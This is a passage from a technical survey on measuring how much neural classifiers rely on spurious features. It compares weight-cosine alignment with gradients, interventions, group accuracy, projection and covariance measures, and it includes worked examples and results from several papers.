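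The order of the neurons is arbitrary too, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains. The seventh neuron in one network has no special relation to the seventh in another, so comparing separately trained networks neuron by neuron is meaningless without first matching the neurons.

Averaging can also hide a shortcut. The earlier classifier with weights (2, 1) can be written as a network with two neurons:

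σ(2x_core + x_spu) − σ(−2x_core − x_spu) = 2x_core + x_spu

The two neurons have input weights (2, 1) and (−2, −1) and output weights 1 and −1. Their cosines with the background axis are 0.45 and −0.45, which average to zero even though the network uses the background exactly as before. Multiplying each cosine by the sign of its neuron's output weight gives 0.45 for both.

Absolute values would also give 0.45 here, but they fail in the opposite case. If two neurons both have input weights (0, 1) but their output weights are 1 and −1, they cancel and the background has no effect, yet each has an absolute cosine of 1.

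### Gradients at individual inputs

The gradient of a class score with respect to a hidden layer's activations includes the effect of the output weights. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, defines a network's "conceptual sensitivity" as the slope of the class score when those activations move along a concept's direction. If only a linear head follows the layer, the slope is the raw projection w · u. Dividing the slope by the gradient's length gives a cosine for each input.

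A slope describes only a small change, whereas replacing a background is a large one. Consider the network

f(x) = x_core + 3σ(x_spu)

and a landbird on land with features (−0.4, −1.2). Its score is −0.4, so the network classifies it correctly. The gradient is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0 with the background axis. Replacing the land with water raises the second feature to 0.8 and the score to 2.0, so the network now predicts "waterbird". The gradient at the new point is (1, 3), with a cosine of 0.95. The true change in score is 2.4, or 1.2 per unit moved, which matches neither slope. Averaging the slope along the whole path gives the right answer, because the background neuron is active for 40% of the path and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

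The concept direction can also be wrong. *Cause and Effect* (2021) trained a network on captioned pictures in which no dog had the caption "cat". The slope of the dog score along the direction for the "cat" caption was still positive for every sample tested. The paper concludes that such slopes are unreliable. However, the direction came from a linear classifier, so it was a decoding direction, and this alone could explain the positive slopes.

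Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) connected the neuron and gradient versions in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. They propose that if the rows of W are a layer's input weights, then WᵀW in a trained network is proportional to the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient at one example. Opposite gradients do not cancel in this average, because g and −g give the same product. For a spurious direction u of length 1, uᵀWᵀWu divided by the sum of all squared weights is a weighted average of the neurons' squared cosines with u. This ratio equals 0.2 for the two-neuron network above, the same as the squared cosine for the linear classifier.

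In an arbitrary network, rescaling individual neurons can break this proportionality, so the proposal depends on how training sets the weights. The proportionality held well in fully connected networks. The two matrices had a correlation of at least 0.97 in the first layer for four face-classification tasks, and the median correlation was above 0.85 across 121 tabular tasks.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used these matrices to find a shortcut in a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. The largest weights were on pixels around the eyes, presumably because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up. Giving every test face the same lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.22.

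### XOR with a linear spurious feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how the input weights of every neuron change while a two-layer ReLU network learns a shortcut. Each input has d coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two coordinates, y = −x₁x₂, which is 1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third coordinate is the spurious attribute. It disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples, so a smaller λ means a stronger correlation. The other coordinates are random noise.

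The core feature, which the paper calls the signal, has no single direction. Positive examples have (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in the first two coordinates, and negative examples have (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Both classes average to (0, 0), so the difference of class means is zero. A network that solves the task needs at least four neurons:

f*(x) = ½[σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂)]

The network's output is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The gradient is (½, −½) at one positive corner and (−½, ½) at the other, so any direction either raises the score at one corner and lowers it at the other, or leaves both unchanged.

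LaBonte and Muthukumar therefore split each neuron's input weights into four perpendicular parts. For a neuron with a positive output weight, the signal part lies along (1, −1) and the opposing part along (1, 1). These two directions swap if the output weight is negative. The spurious part is the weight on x₃, and the last part contains the weights on noise. For example, a neuron with a positive output weight and input weights (3, 1, 2) has a signal part of (1, −1, 0), an opposing part of (2, 2, 0) and a spurious part of (0, 0, 2).

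Training starts from small random weights and goes through three phases:

- **Phase Ia.** Because x₃ usually agrees with the label, training raises the spurious weight of neurons with positive output weights and lowers it for the others. Within a short time, every neuron's spurious weight has the same sign as its output weight. This is the arrangement in the cancellation example, where the spurious weights roughly average out across neurons but their effects on the output add up.
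- **Phase Ib.** The spurious weights grow exponentially. The signal parts also grow in proportion to their size, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d. By the end, the network's predictions follow x₃ for almost all inputs.
- **Phase II.** Most training takes place in this phase. Majority examples now have large margins, so they push less on the weights. Spurious growth slows, and the growth of the signal is suppressed exponentially as the margins increase.

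The paper plots the lengths of the four parts, which determine the cosines. With d = 100, a random neuron typically starts with an absolute cosine of about 0.1 with the spurious axis. By the end of Phase Ib, the spurious part is larger than the other parts combined by a large constant factor. If that factor is 10, the absolute cosine is at least 0.995.

The main theorem holds when λ is much smaller than 1/log d and the learning rate η, number of neurons, initial weights and batch size meet certain conditions. After about log(d)/η steps, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a constant C, majority accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) and minority accuracy is at most d^(−C). As d grows, the network gets almost every minority example wrong, although a similar number of steps would be enough to learn XOR without the spurious feature.

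The condition on λ means that the minority share must shrink to zero as d grows. Only the analysis of Phase II uses this condition. The main simulation used d = 100, λ = 0.1, 10 neurons, a learning rate of 0.05, initial weight vectors of length 0.01 and batches of 5,000 examples. The predicted phases still appeared, although a λ of 0.1 is not much smaller than 1/log 100, which is about 0.22. The proof covers only two-layer networks with binary inputs, one signal and one spurious feature, and does not cover what happens if training continues for longer.

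### Separate signal and spurious neurons

If λ stays constant as d grows, the minority examples eventually stop the spurious weights from growing. In a simplified model with one neuron, this happens when the spurious margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.1, the margin is log 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 90%. Since x₃ agrees with the label 90% of the time, training no longer increases or decreases the margin.

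The signal part of the weights keeps growing because both majority and minority examples increase it. If its length is 0.001 when the spurious weight stops growing, the simplified model predicts that it will overtake the spurious part after about 84/η steps for λ = 0.01 and about 18/η steps for λ = 0.1. The time rises to 33/η steps for λ = 0.4 because the model sets the output weight equal to the spurious weight, which is small when the correlation is weak. The formula may therefore predict poorly for networks in which other neurons can learn the signal.

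In simulations with larger λ, some neurons learned the signal and had little spurious weight, while others kept the spurious feature and had little signal weight. Minority accuracy could reach 100% even though the spurious neurons remained.

These separate subnetworks make a single cosine hard to interpret. Add two spurious neurons to the perfect XOR network, with output weights b and −b:

f(x) = f*(x) + b[σ(x₃) − σ(−x₃)] = f*(x) + b x₃

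Minority examples have a margin of 1 − b, so they are all classified correctly when b = 0.1 and all misclassified when b = 2. The table compares several measures of alignment with the spurious axis.

| Measure | b = 0.1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Average absolute cosine of the six neurons | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The same average, weighted by \|a\|‖w‖ | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Cosine of the average gradient | 1 | 1 |
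| Cosine of the gradient at any one example | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The unweighted average cannot distinguish the two networks because, for any b, four neurons have a cosine of 0 and two have an absolute cosine of 1. The average gradient is worse because its signal part cancels over the four corners, so it points along the spurious axis even when the network makes no mistakes. Computing the cosine at each example before averaging avoids this problem.

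### The order in which features align

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already reported such subnetworks in *Complexity Matters*. They trained two-layer networks on binary features and plotted the weights of individual neurons over time. In one task, the label was the product of 10 core coordinates, and the product of 4 spurious coordinates agreed with it in 90% of the examples. Almost all the neurons that learned the spurious coordinates kept most of their weight on them, while other neurons gradually shifted toward the core coordinates. At high agreement rates, the total weight in the spurious subnetwork remained high even after long training, but at 60% agreement it fell as the network learned the core feature.

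Qiu and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on balanced data reduced the output weights of spurious neurons relative to those of core neurons. This retraining doesn't change the neurons' input weights, so their cosines with the spurious direction stay the same even if the predictions improve greatly. On image tasks, Qiu and colleagues fitted one head for the core feature and another for the spurious one, and few neurons had large weights in both. Li and colleagues assume from the start of their analysis that core and shortcut neurons are disjoint.

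A network can learn the core and spurious features at the same time, rather than learning the spurious feature first. Qiu and colleagues observed this with functions that a network can learn in small steps. In such a case, measuring alignment early in training would not isolate the shortcut.

Lim and colleagues explain the usual order in which features are learned with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another. A network learns the kernel's top eigenfunctions fastest, and in their Waterbirds experiment these depended mainly on the background. Their theory for linear networks also explains why the preference can last. In an example where the data form clusters whose means are orthogonal unit vectors and the variance within clusters is 1, the final weight is 0.32 on the direction of a cluster with 47.5% of the data and 0.02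 on that of a cluster with 2.5%. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71, so most of the imbalance disappears.

The order in which a network learns directions also depends on the optimizer. Dragutinović and Ranganath (2026) studied two-layer linear networks that start from tiny weights in *To Use or Not to Use Muon*. With gradient descent, the neurons align first with the input direction most strongly related to the output, then with the next. If one direction is four times as strong as another, the network learns it in about a quarter of the time. A simplified version of Muon, an optimizer that equalizes the size of each update across directions, learns both at the same rate and finishes the weaker one first. Dragutinović and Ranganath suggest that Muon may therefore be more prone to fitting spurious features. By the same reasoning, gradient descent would favor a shortcut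 that is the strongest direction in the data.

### Changes in weights during fine-tuning

When engineers fine-tune a pretrained model, most of its weights reflect earlier training. Subtracting the old weights isolates what the new data changed:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

A singular value decomposition expresses the weight update as a sum of rank-one matrices, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from the largest singular value σᵢ to the smallest. For a unit layer input along vᵢ, the update adds a response of size σᵢ along uᵢ. The cosine between a spurious direction and each vᵢ would show which parts of the update respond to the spurious attribute.

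In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) tested this structure indirectly by deleting the parts with the smallest singular values. They fine-tuned three language models on four classification tasks with natural shortcuts, such as word overlap between two sentences. Keeping only the largest 5% to 20% of singular values reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. In the comparison on CivilComments, keeping the smallest values or a random selection worked less well.

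Sun and Troitskii propose that the main task occupies the largest parts of the update and the shortcut the smallest. But deleting most of an update also moves a model back toward its original weights, which may have been less biased. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects without examining the singular vectors. They also chose the best cutoff for each model and task from its measured gap, which requires group labels and makes the reported reductions somewhat optimistic.

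In another experiment, they added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive ones. Shrinking the fine-tuning update raised accuracy from about 51% to 87% while the gap fell toward zero, because the original model could already do the task and fine-tuning had taught it only the shortcut. In this experiment, the shortcut was not confined to the small singular values. The XOR theorem and the results of Lim and colleagues also associate shortcuts with dominant directions. Both concern training on strongly biased data, whereas a pretrained model may already represent the real task well, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

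*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examined the singular vectors in CLIP. Most of the vectors matched the subject of the fine-tuning data. For a flower dataset, the top vectors corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers". This supports the first half of the proposal, but the study did not look for shortcuts in the remaining vectors.

The size of a weight update does not reliably indicate its effect on behavior. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a 64-layer coding model trained with different rewards. Their weights differed by similar amounts in almost every layer, but swapping layers between them showed that the middle half of the layers caused the difference in behavior.

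Even alignment with the right direction can be ambiguous, because updates to a weight matrix can have different patterns of weights along the same direction. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited a direction in a model's weights to change its behavior, then fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning barely reversed the edit in the weights, even though its update was 2.9 times larger along this direction than along random ones. The update's pattern had an average cosine of only 0.07 with the pattern that would have reversed the edit, and fine-tuning restored just 0.4% of the original weights along the direction. The behavior sometimes returned substantially anyway.

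Small changes in cosine similarity can also matter. In experiments reported in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), the learned features had a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with the true ones after fine-tuning, an angle of only 4.4 degrees, but this distortion still made predictions worse.

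## Checking the cosine against interventions and group accuracy

The cosine estimates a classifier's reliance on an attribute from the weights alone. More direct tests include changing the attribute in the input, comparing accuracy across groups, and removing the spurious direction from the features. These tests have weaknesses too, so a result that conflicts with the cosine doesn't always mean the cosine is wrong.

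### Changing the attribute in the input

In the two-feature example with weights (2, 1), the classifier correctly classifies 91% of birds on matching backgrounds and 67% on mismatched ones. A matching background always raises the margin, so swapping backgrounds changes the prediction for exactly 24% of birds, the difference between the two accuracies. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, define a related measure, robust error, which uses each example's worst loss over all values of the spurious attribute. Here the worst background is always the mismatched one, so the robust accuracy is 67%.

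In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) made matched pairs of images for Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the scene and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. They define a cue's effect as the drop in the predicted class's score when they remove the cue. To compare training methods, they measure how far the predictions remain from those for images without the cue, as a fraction of the original distance.

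| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, remaining influence | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| JTT | 88.2% | 0.68 | 65.0% | 0.74 |
| Balanced head retraining | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |

By this definition an unaltered network should score exactly 1, so the reference for these methods is unclear, and comparing the rows is more informative than the values themselves. The three remedies raised worst-group accuracy a great deal but left much of the cue's influence in place. This is possible because the cue can change a network's output score without moving it across the decision boundary.

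The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer where it is made. Wang and Lu replaced the internal features at the cue's location with those from the matched image, one layer at a time. On Waterbirds, doing this in early layers undid much of the cue's effect, but it typically stopped working about 60% of the way through the network. By then the information had usually begun to spread to other locations. A small effect from a local edit in a late layer is therefore weak evidence against a shortcut.

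For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used one language model to remove a suspect pattern from a sentence pair and another to check that the correct label stayed the same. It then measured how much the probability of the label associated with the pattern fell. Of ten patterns that correlated with labels in MNLI, nine affected the language model BERT and six affected its successor RoBERTa. The odds of a contradiction in the data were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but this pattern had no confirmed effect on either model.

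Such edits cannot hold everything else fixed. They often remove several patterns at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each. They can also hide an effect. In film reviews, none of the 13 sentiment-word patterns tested had a significant effect, but this doesn't show that the classifier ignores such words, because an edit that keeps a review positive presumably replaces one positive word with another.

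Other tests give the classifier only part of the input. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses images with only the object or only the shortcut, and fills the rest with the average background. In the two-feature example, this means setting the other feature to zero. Accuracy with either feature alone is then 84% for any positive weights, whether (100, 1) or (1, 100). The test shows that a classifier can use a cue alone, but not how much the cue affects its predictions on complete images.

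*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) adds a pattern to complete test images and counts how often the probability of the associated class rises by more than a small threshold. In datasets of at least 50,000 examples, one to three training examples with the pattern were enough to produce an effect. A shortcut this rare would hardly show up in group accuracies.

### Accuracy on balanced groups

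In the two-feature example, the gap between majority and minority accuracy is also 24 points, because the groups differ only in background. In real data, minority images may be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual pose, and the gap then overstates the background's effect.

Minority groups are also small. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that scarce minority examples in the validation data made model selection unreliable. If a group's true accuracy is 67%, the standard error of the estimate is about 6 percentage points with 56 images and 15 with ten. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several such estimates, so it also tends to be too low.

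Relying on a spurious feature doesn't always reduce accuracy. Khani and Liang give an example with core features z₁ and z₂, a target of 2z₁ + 2z₂ and a spurious feature s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and a target of 2. The shortest weight vector that fits it has weights of 1 on z₁, 0 on z₂ and 1 on s, so its cosine with the spurious axis is 0.71. For a test example with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, the target is 2 and the model predicts α, while a model trained without s predicts 0. The spurious feature helps if α is 1 and hurts if α is −1, although the cosine is the same. They also prove that removing the spurious feature isn't guaranteed to help even when the label and the feature are balanced in both training and test data.

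### Projecting out the spurious direction

When the input is hard to edit, researchers can edit the features. Projecting out a direction u of length 1, as in the edits to reward models, lowers a linear head's score by

w · z − w · (z − (z · u)u) = (w · u)(z · u)

The first factor is the raw projection of the weights, and the second depends on the example. For the earlier waterbird on land, with features (0.4, −1.2), the product is 1 × (−1.2), so subtracting it raises the score from −0.4 to 0.8. If an example has z · u = 0, its score stays the same whatever the cosine is.

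Projecting out the background for all birds turns the weights (2, 1) into (2, 0). Majority accuracy falls from 91% to 84%, and minority accuracy rises from 67% to 84%. *BiasFlow* summarizes these changes as AblGap, the absolute difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy, which is 24 points here. AblGap is also 24 points for the weights (2, −1), which use the background in the opposite way, so the signed changes are more informative.

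The amount removed, z · u, is not always the background's contribution. Suppose the background feature were 10 higher in every image and a constant of −10 cancelled this. Projection would remove the 10 but not the constant, and the classifier would call almost every bird a landbird. Replacing z · u with its average instead of zero avoids this. *LIBERTy* (2026) points out a related problem with LEACE, a method that removes all linearly encoded information about an attribute with as little distortion as possible. Erasure makes sense for a symptom that a patient may or may not have, but not for gender, which has no "absent" value. Land and water are also alternatives to each other, so projection at best shows the effect of an average background, not of swapping land for water or the reverse.

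The result of projection also depends on the coordinates. If we replace the second feature in the two-feature example with 2x_core + x_spu, the weights (0, 1) give the same scores as before, and a change of background still moves the features along (0, 1). But the cosine is now 1, and projecting out (0, 1) gives every bird a score of zero because it removes the bird's contribution as well as the background's. Exchanging backgrounds in the input would still change only 24% of predictions.

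Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that ordinary projection generally has this problem. They also repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction, counting how many removals the procedure accepted. With one set of coordinates it stopped after one removal in all 20 runs, but after they mixed the coordinates it always accepted at least two. The result doesn't depend on the coordinates if the projection uses a distance measure that transforms with the features, such as one based on their covariance. In the example, using the within-group covariance removes only x_spu and leaves a score of 2x_core.

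Removing an attribute from a real network can similarly reduce accuracy on the main task. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents an oblique projection that reduces such damage and keeps the features' covariance with the label unchanged.

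A control helps separate the effect of removing the attribute from general damage. A random direction is a weak control, because in 2,048 dimensions it contains on average only 1/2,048 of the variance. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore matches the random removals to the real one in energy. It also attributes one null result to the easiness of the task, on which BERT was already 96.3% accurate before the removal. On tasks this easy, changes in score are more sensitive than changes in accuracy.

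The direction itself may also be wrong. Vitry and colleagues (2026) describe spurious directions that affect a vision model's decisions but may differ from the annotated ones, so projecting out an annotated direction could leave them in place. An attribute can also look important because it appears with a real shortcut in the test data. *ICON decomposition* (2026) tests for this with a network that had learned to use a microscope artifact in images of skin lesions. The test images also contained timestamps, which were absent from training but often appeared with the artifact. The paper's importance measure stayed near zero for concepts the network had not learned. A difference of means for the timestamp would instead include part of the artifact's direction.

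### Replacing the core feature

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, change the core feature instead of the spurious one. They might put a truck in front of a boat's blue background and check whether the output still leans toward "boat". Their measure is

C = Cov( f(x̃_core, x_spu), y )

where y is the original label and x̃_core is an independent draw of the core feature. The new core feature carries no information about the original label, so any covariance must come through the spurious feature.

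For a linear classifier in the two-feature example, C is the spurious weight times the covariance between x_spu and y. This covariance is 0.9 when background and label agree in 95% of cases. The table compares C with the cosine.

| Case | Cosine | C |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (2, 1) | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Background feature × 5, weight ÷ 5 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Weight of 10 on a constant feature | 0.10 | 0.9 |
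| Background shift ÷ 10 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Weights (20, 10) | 0.45 | 9 |
| Background and label uncorrelated | 0.45 | 0 |

The covariance gives sensible results in the second, third and fourth rows, where the cosine is misleading. It is defined for the whole function, so it needs neither a spurious direction nor a single weight vector and can be used for networks with hidden layers. But it depends on the scale of the output, and it is zero on balanced data even if the classifier uses the background. It therefore measures how much a classifier exploits a particular correlation, not its reliance in general.

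Dividing C by the standard deviations of the output and the label makes it independent of scale. For the weights (2, 1), the output has a variance of 10 after the replacement, so the result is 0.9/√10, or 0.28. This equals the cosine (0.45) times the correlation between the spurious feature and the label (0.64). This relation holds whenever the features have equal variance and are uncorrelated after the replacement.

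The cosine C also gives a limit on performance when the core and spurious features are independent. Suppose the output and the label both have mean 0 and variance 1. The spurious feature then accounts for at least C² of the output's variance. The core feature can account for at most the remaining 1 − C², so the output's correlation with the label is at most √(1 − C²). The mean squared error is therefore at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). For C = 0.28, this lower bound is only 0.08, while the actual error in the example is 0.74, mostly because of noise.

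Bombari and Mondelli derive a formula for C in linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. The next table applies it to two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, where the label equals the core feature. Their theorem concerns large datasets with many features, so it does not cover this example, which only illustrates how the formula behaves. The effective penalty, τ, increases with the penalty used in training.

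| Effective penalty τ | C | Cosine with the spurious axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

Strong penalties shrink the output and therefore C, but the cosine keeps rising, so it is the better measure at those penalties if only the sign of the output matters. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, C is positive and still increasing with the penalty at the penalty that minimizes ordinary test loss. Tuning the penalty on data with the same bias therefore favors some use of the spurious feature. In their experiments, two-layer networks had a substantial C even with almost no penalty. They explain this with a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, which behaves like linear regression with a penalty even when training includes none.

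### Alignment and accuracy in BiasFlow

*BiasFlow* compares alignment with worst-group accuracy in trained networks. For two classes, its alignment index, IBMI, is the squared cosine between the difference of class means and the pooled difference of attribute means. The table gives its results for ResNet-18 networks on CelebA, averaged over three runs. LfF and DebiAN use a second network to counteract bias. Within-class separation is the average squared distance between the mean features of men and women with the same hair label, divided by the number of features.

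| Training method | IBMI | Within-class separation | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new biased head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.404 | 0.090 | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| LfF | 0.681 | 0.298 | 58.7% | 44.8% |
| DebiAN | 0.513 | 0.154 | 64.4% | 45.4% |
| Balanced head retraining | 0.502 | 0.063 | 80.6% | 42.2% |
| JTT | 0.609 | 0.037 | 81.1% | 36.5% |
| Group DRO | 0.466 | 0.074 | 86.3% | 40.7% |

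JTT and group DRO have higher alignment than ordinary training and much higher worst-group accuracy. One reason may be that the pooled attribute difference includes class content. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the attribute agrees with the label in 65% of images, and class and attribute move the features along perpendicular axes. If they move the features equally far, IBMI is 0.30. If the class moves them five times as far as the attribute does, IBMI rises to 0.75, because the pooled attribute difference is then mostly class content. But IBMI is also 0.75 if the attribute moves them five times as far as the class does, so a higher value can accompany either better or worse features.

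Both cases seem to occur, based on the within-class separations. The separation is lower than with ordinary training for JTT and group DRO and higher for LfF and DebiAN, although IBMI is higher for all four. This explanation is tentative because the separation depends on the scale of the features.

The relationship is also weak, with a rank correlation of only 0.03 between IBMI and worst-group accuracy across the six methods. Head retraining leaves the features of a separate, ordinarily trained network unchanged, yet its IBMI differs from that of ordinary training by 0.098, more than the 0.062 difference between group DRO and ordinary training. On Waterbirds, JTT lowered IBMI from 0.357 to 0.060, while worst-group accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.8%.

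None of this shows that a high cosine between a head's weights and the spurious direction is harmless, because two heads on the same features have the same IBMI no matter how differently they use the attribute.

### New heads on frozen features

The last column of the table gives the results for new heads that *BiasFlow* fitted to each network's frozen features on the original biased data. Group DRO dropped to 40.7%, about level with ordinary training. Heads fitted to balanced data reached roughly 79% to 84% on all the networks. The same features could therefore support a good or a bad classifier, depending largely on the training data, although the two kinds of new head also used different optimizers.

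A refitted head does not show what the original head used, and *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) likewise separates audits of frozen features from tests of a fully trained classifier. Frozen features would also suit a test of weight alignment, because both heads share the same spurious direction and differ only in their weights. If the cosine tracks reliance, it should be clearly larger for the head with 40.7%.

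*BiasFlow* also tested a training penalty on the within-class separation. Adding the penalty to group DRO raised the new head's worst-group accuracy from 40.7% to 64.1% and lowered a probe's accuracy for gender from 92.5% to 72.2%. But the protection did not last when the features could change. After 30 more epochs of ordinary training on the biased data, worst-group accuracy was 44.4% with the penalty and 42.6% without it.

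An input-level test gave a clearer result. When half of the ImageNet training images had watermarks, the penalty raised accuracy on a watermark test from 52.6% to 75.6%. AblGap fell from 0.161 to 0.001, so the projection and input tests gave consistent results.

### When the cosine and the intervention disagree

A comparison between the cosine and an intervention is easiest to interpret if the intervention results include score changes in standard deviations as well as changed predictions. In the table, a "high" cosine is well above the values for unrelated directions.

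| Cosine | Intervention effect | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The classifier uses the attribute along the estimated direction. Or the edit also changes the core feature, and the same edited pairs supplied the direction. |
| High | Small | The direction contains class information or another attribute. The attribute barely moves the features. Scores change, but large margins keep the predictions the same. A local edit came too late in the network. |
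| Low | Large | The attribute moves the features a long way. The estimated direction is noisy or is a decoding direction. The classifier uses the attribute along a different direction. Weights on constant or noisy features lengthen the weight vector. The edit also changes the core feature. |
| Low | Small | The classifier probably does not rely on the attribute in the tested examples. Or the edit does not reproduce the attribute as it occurs in real data, and the direction has the same flaw. |
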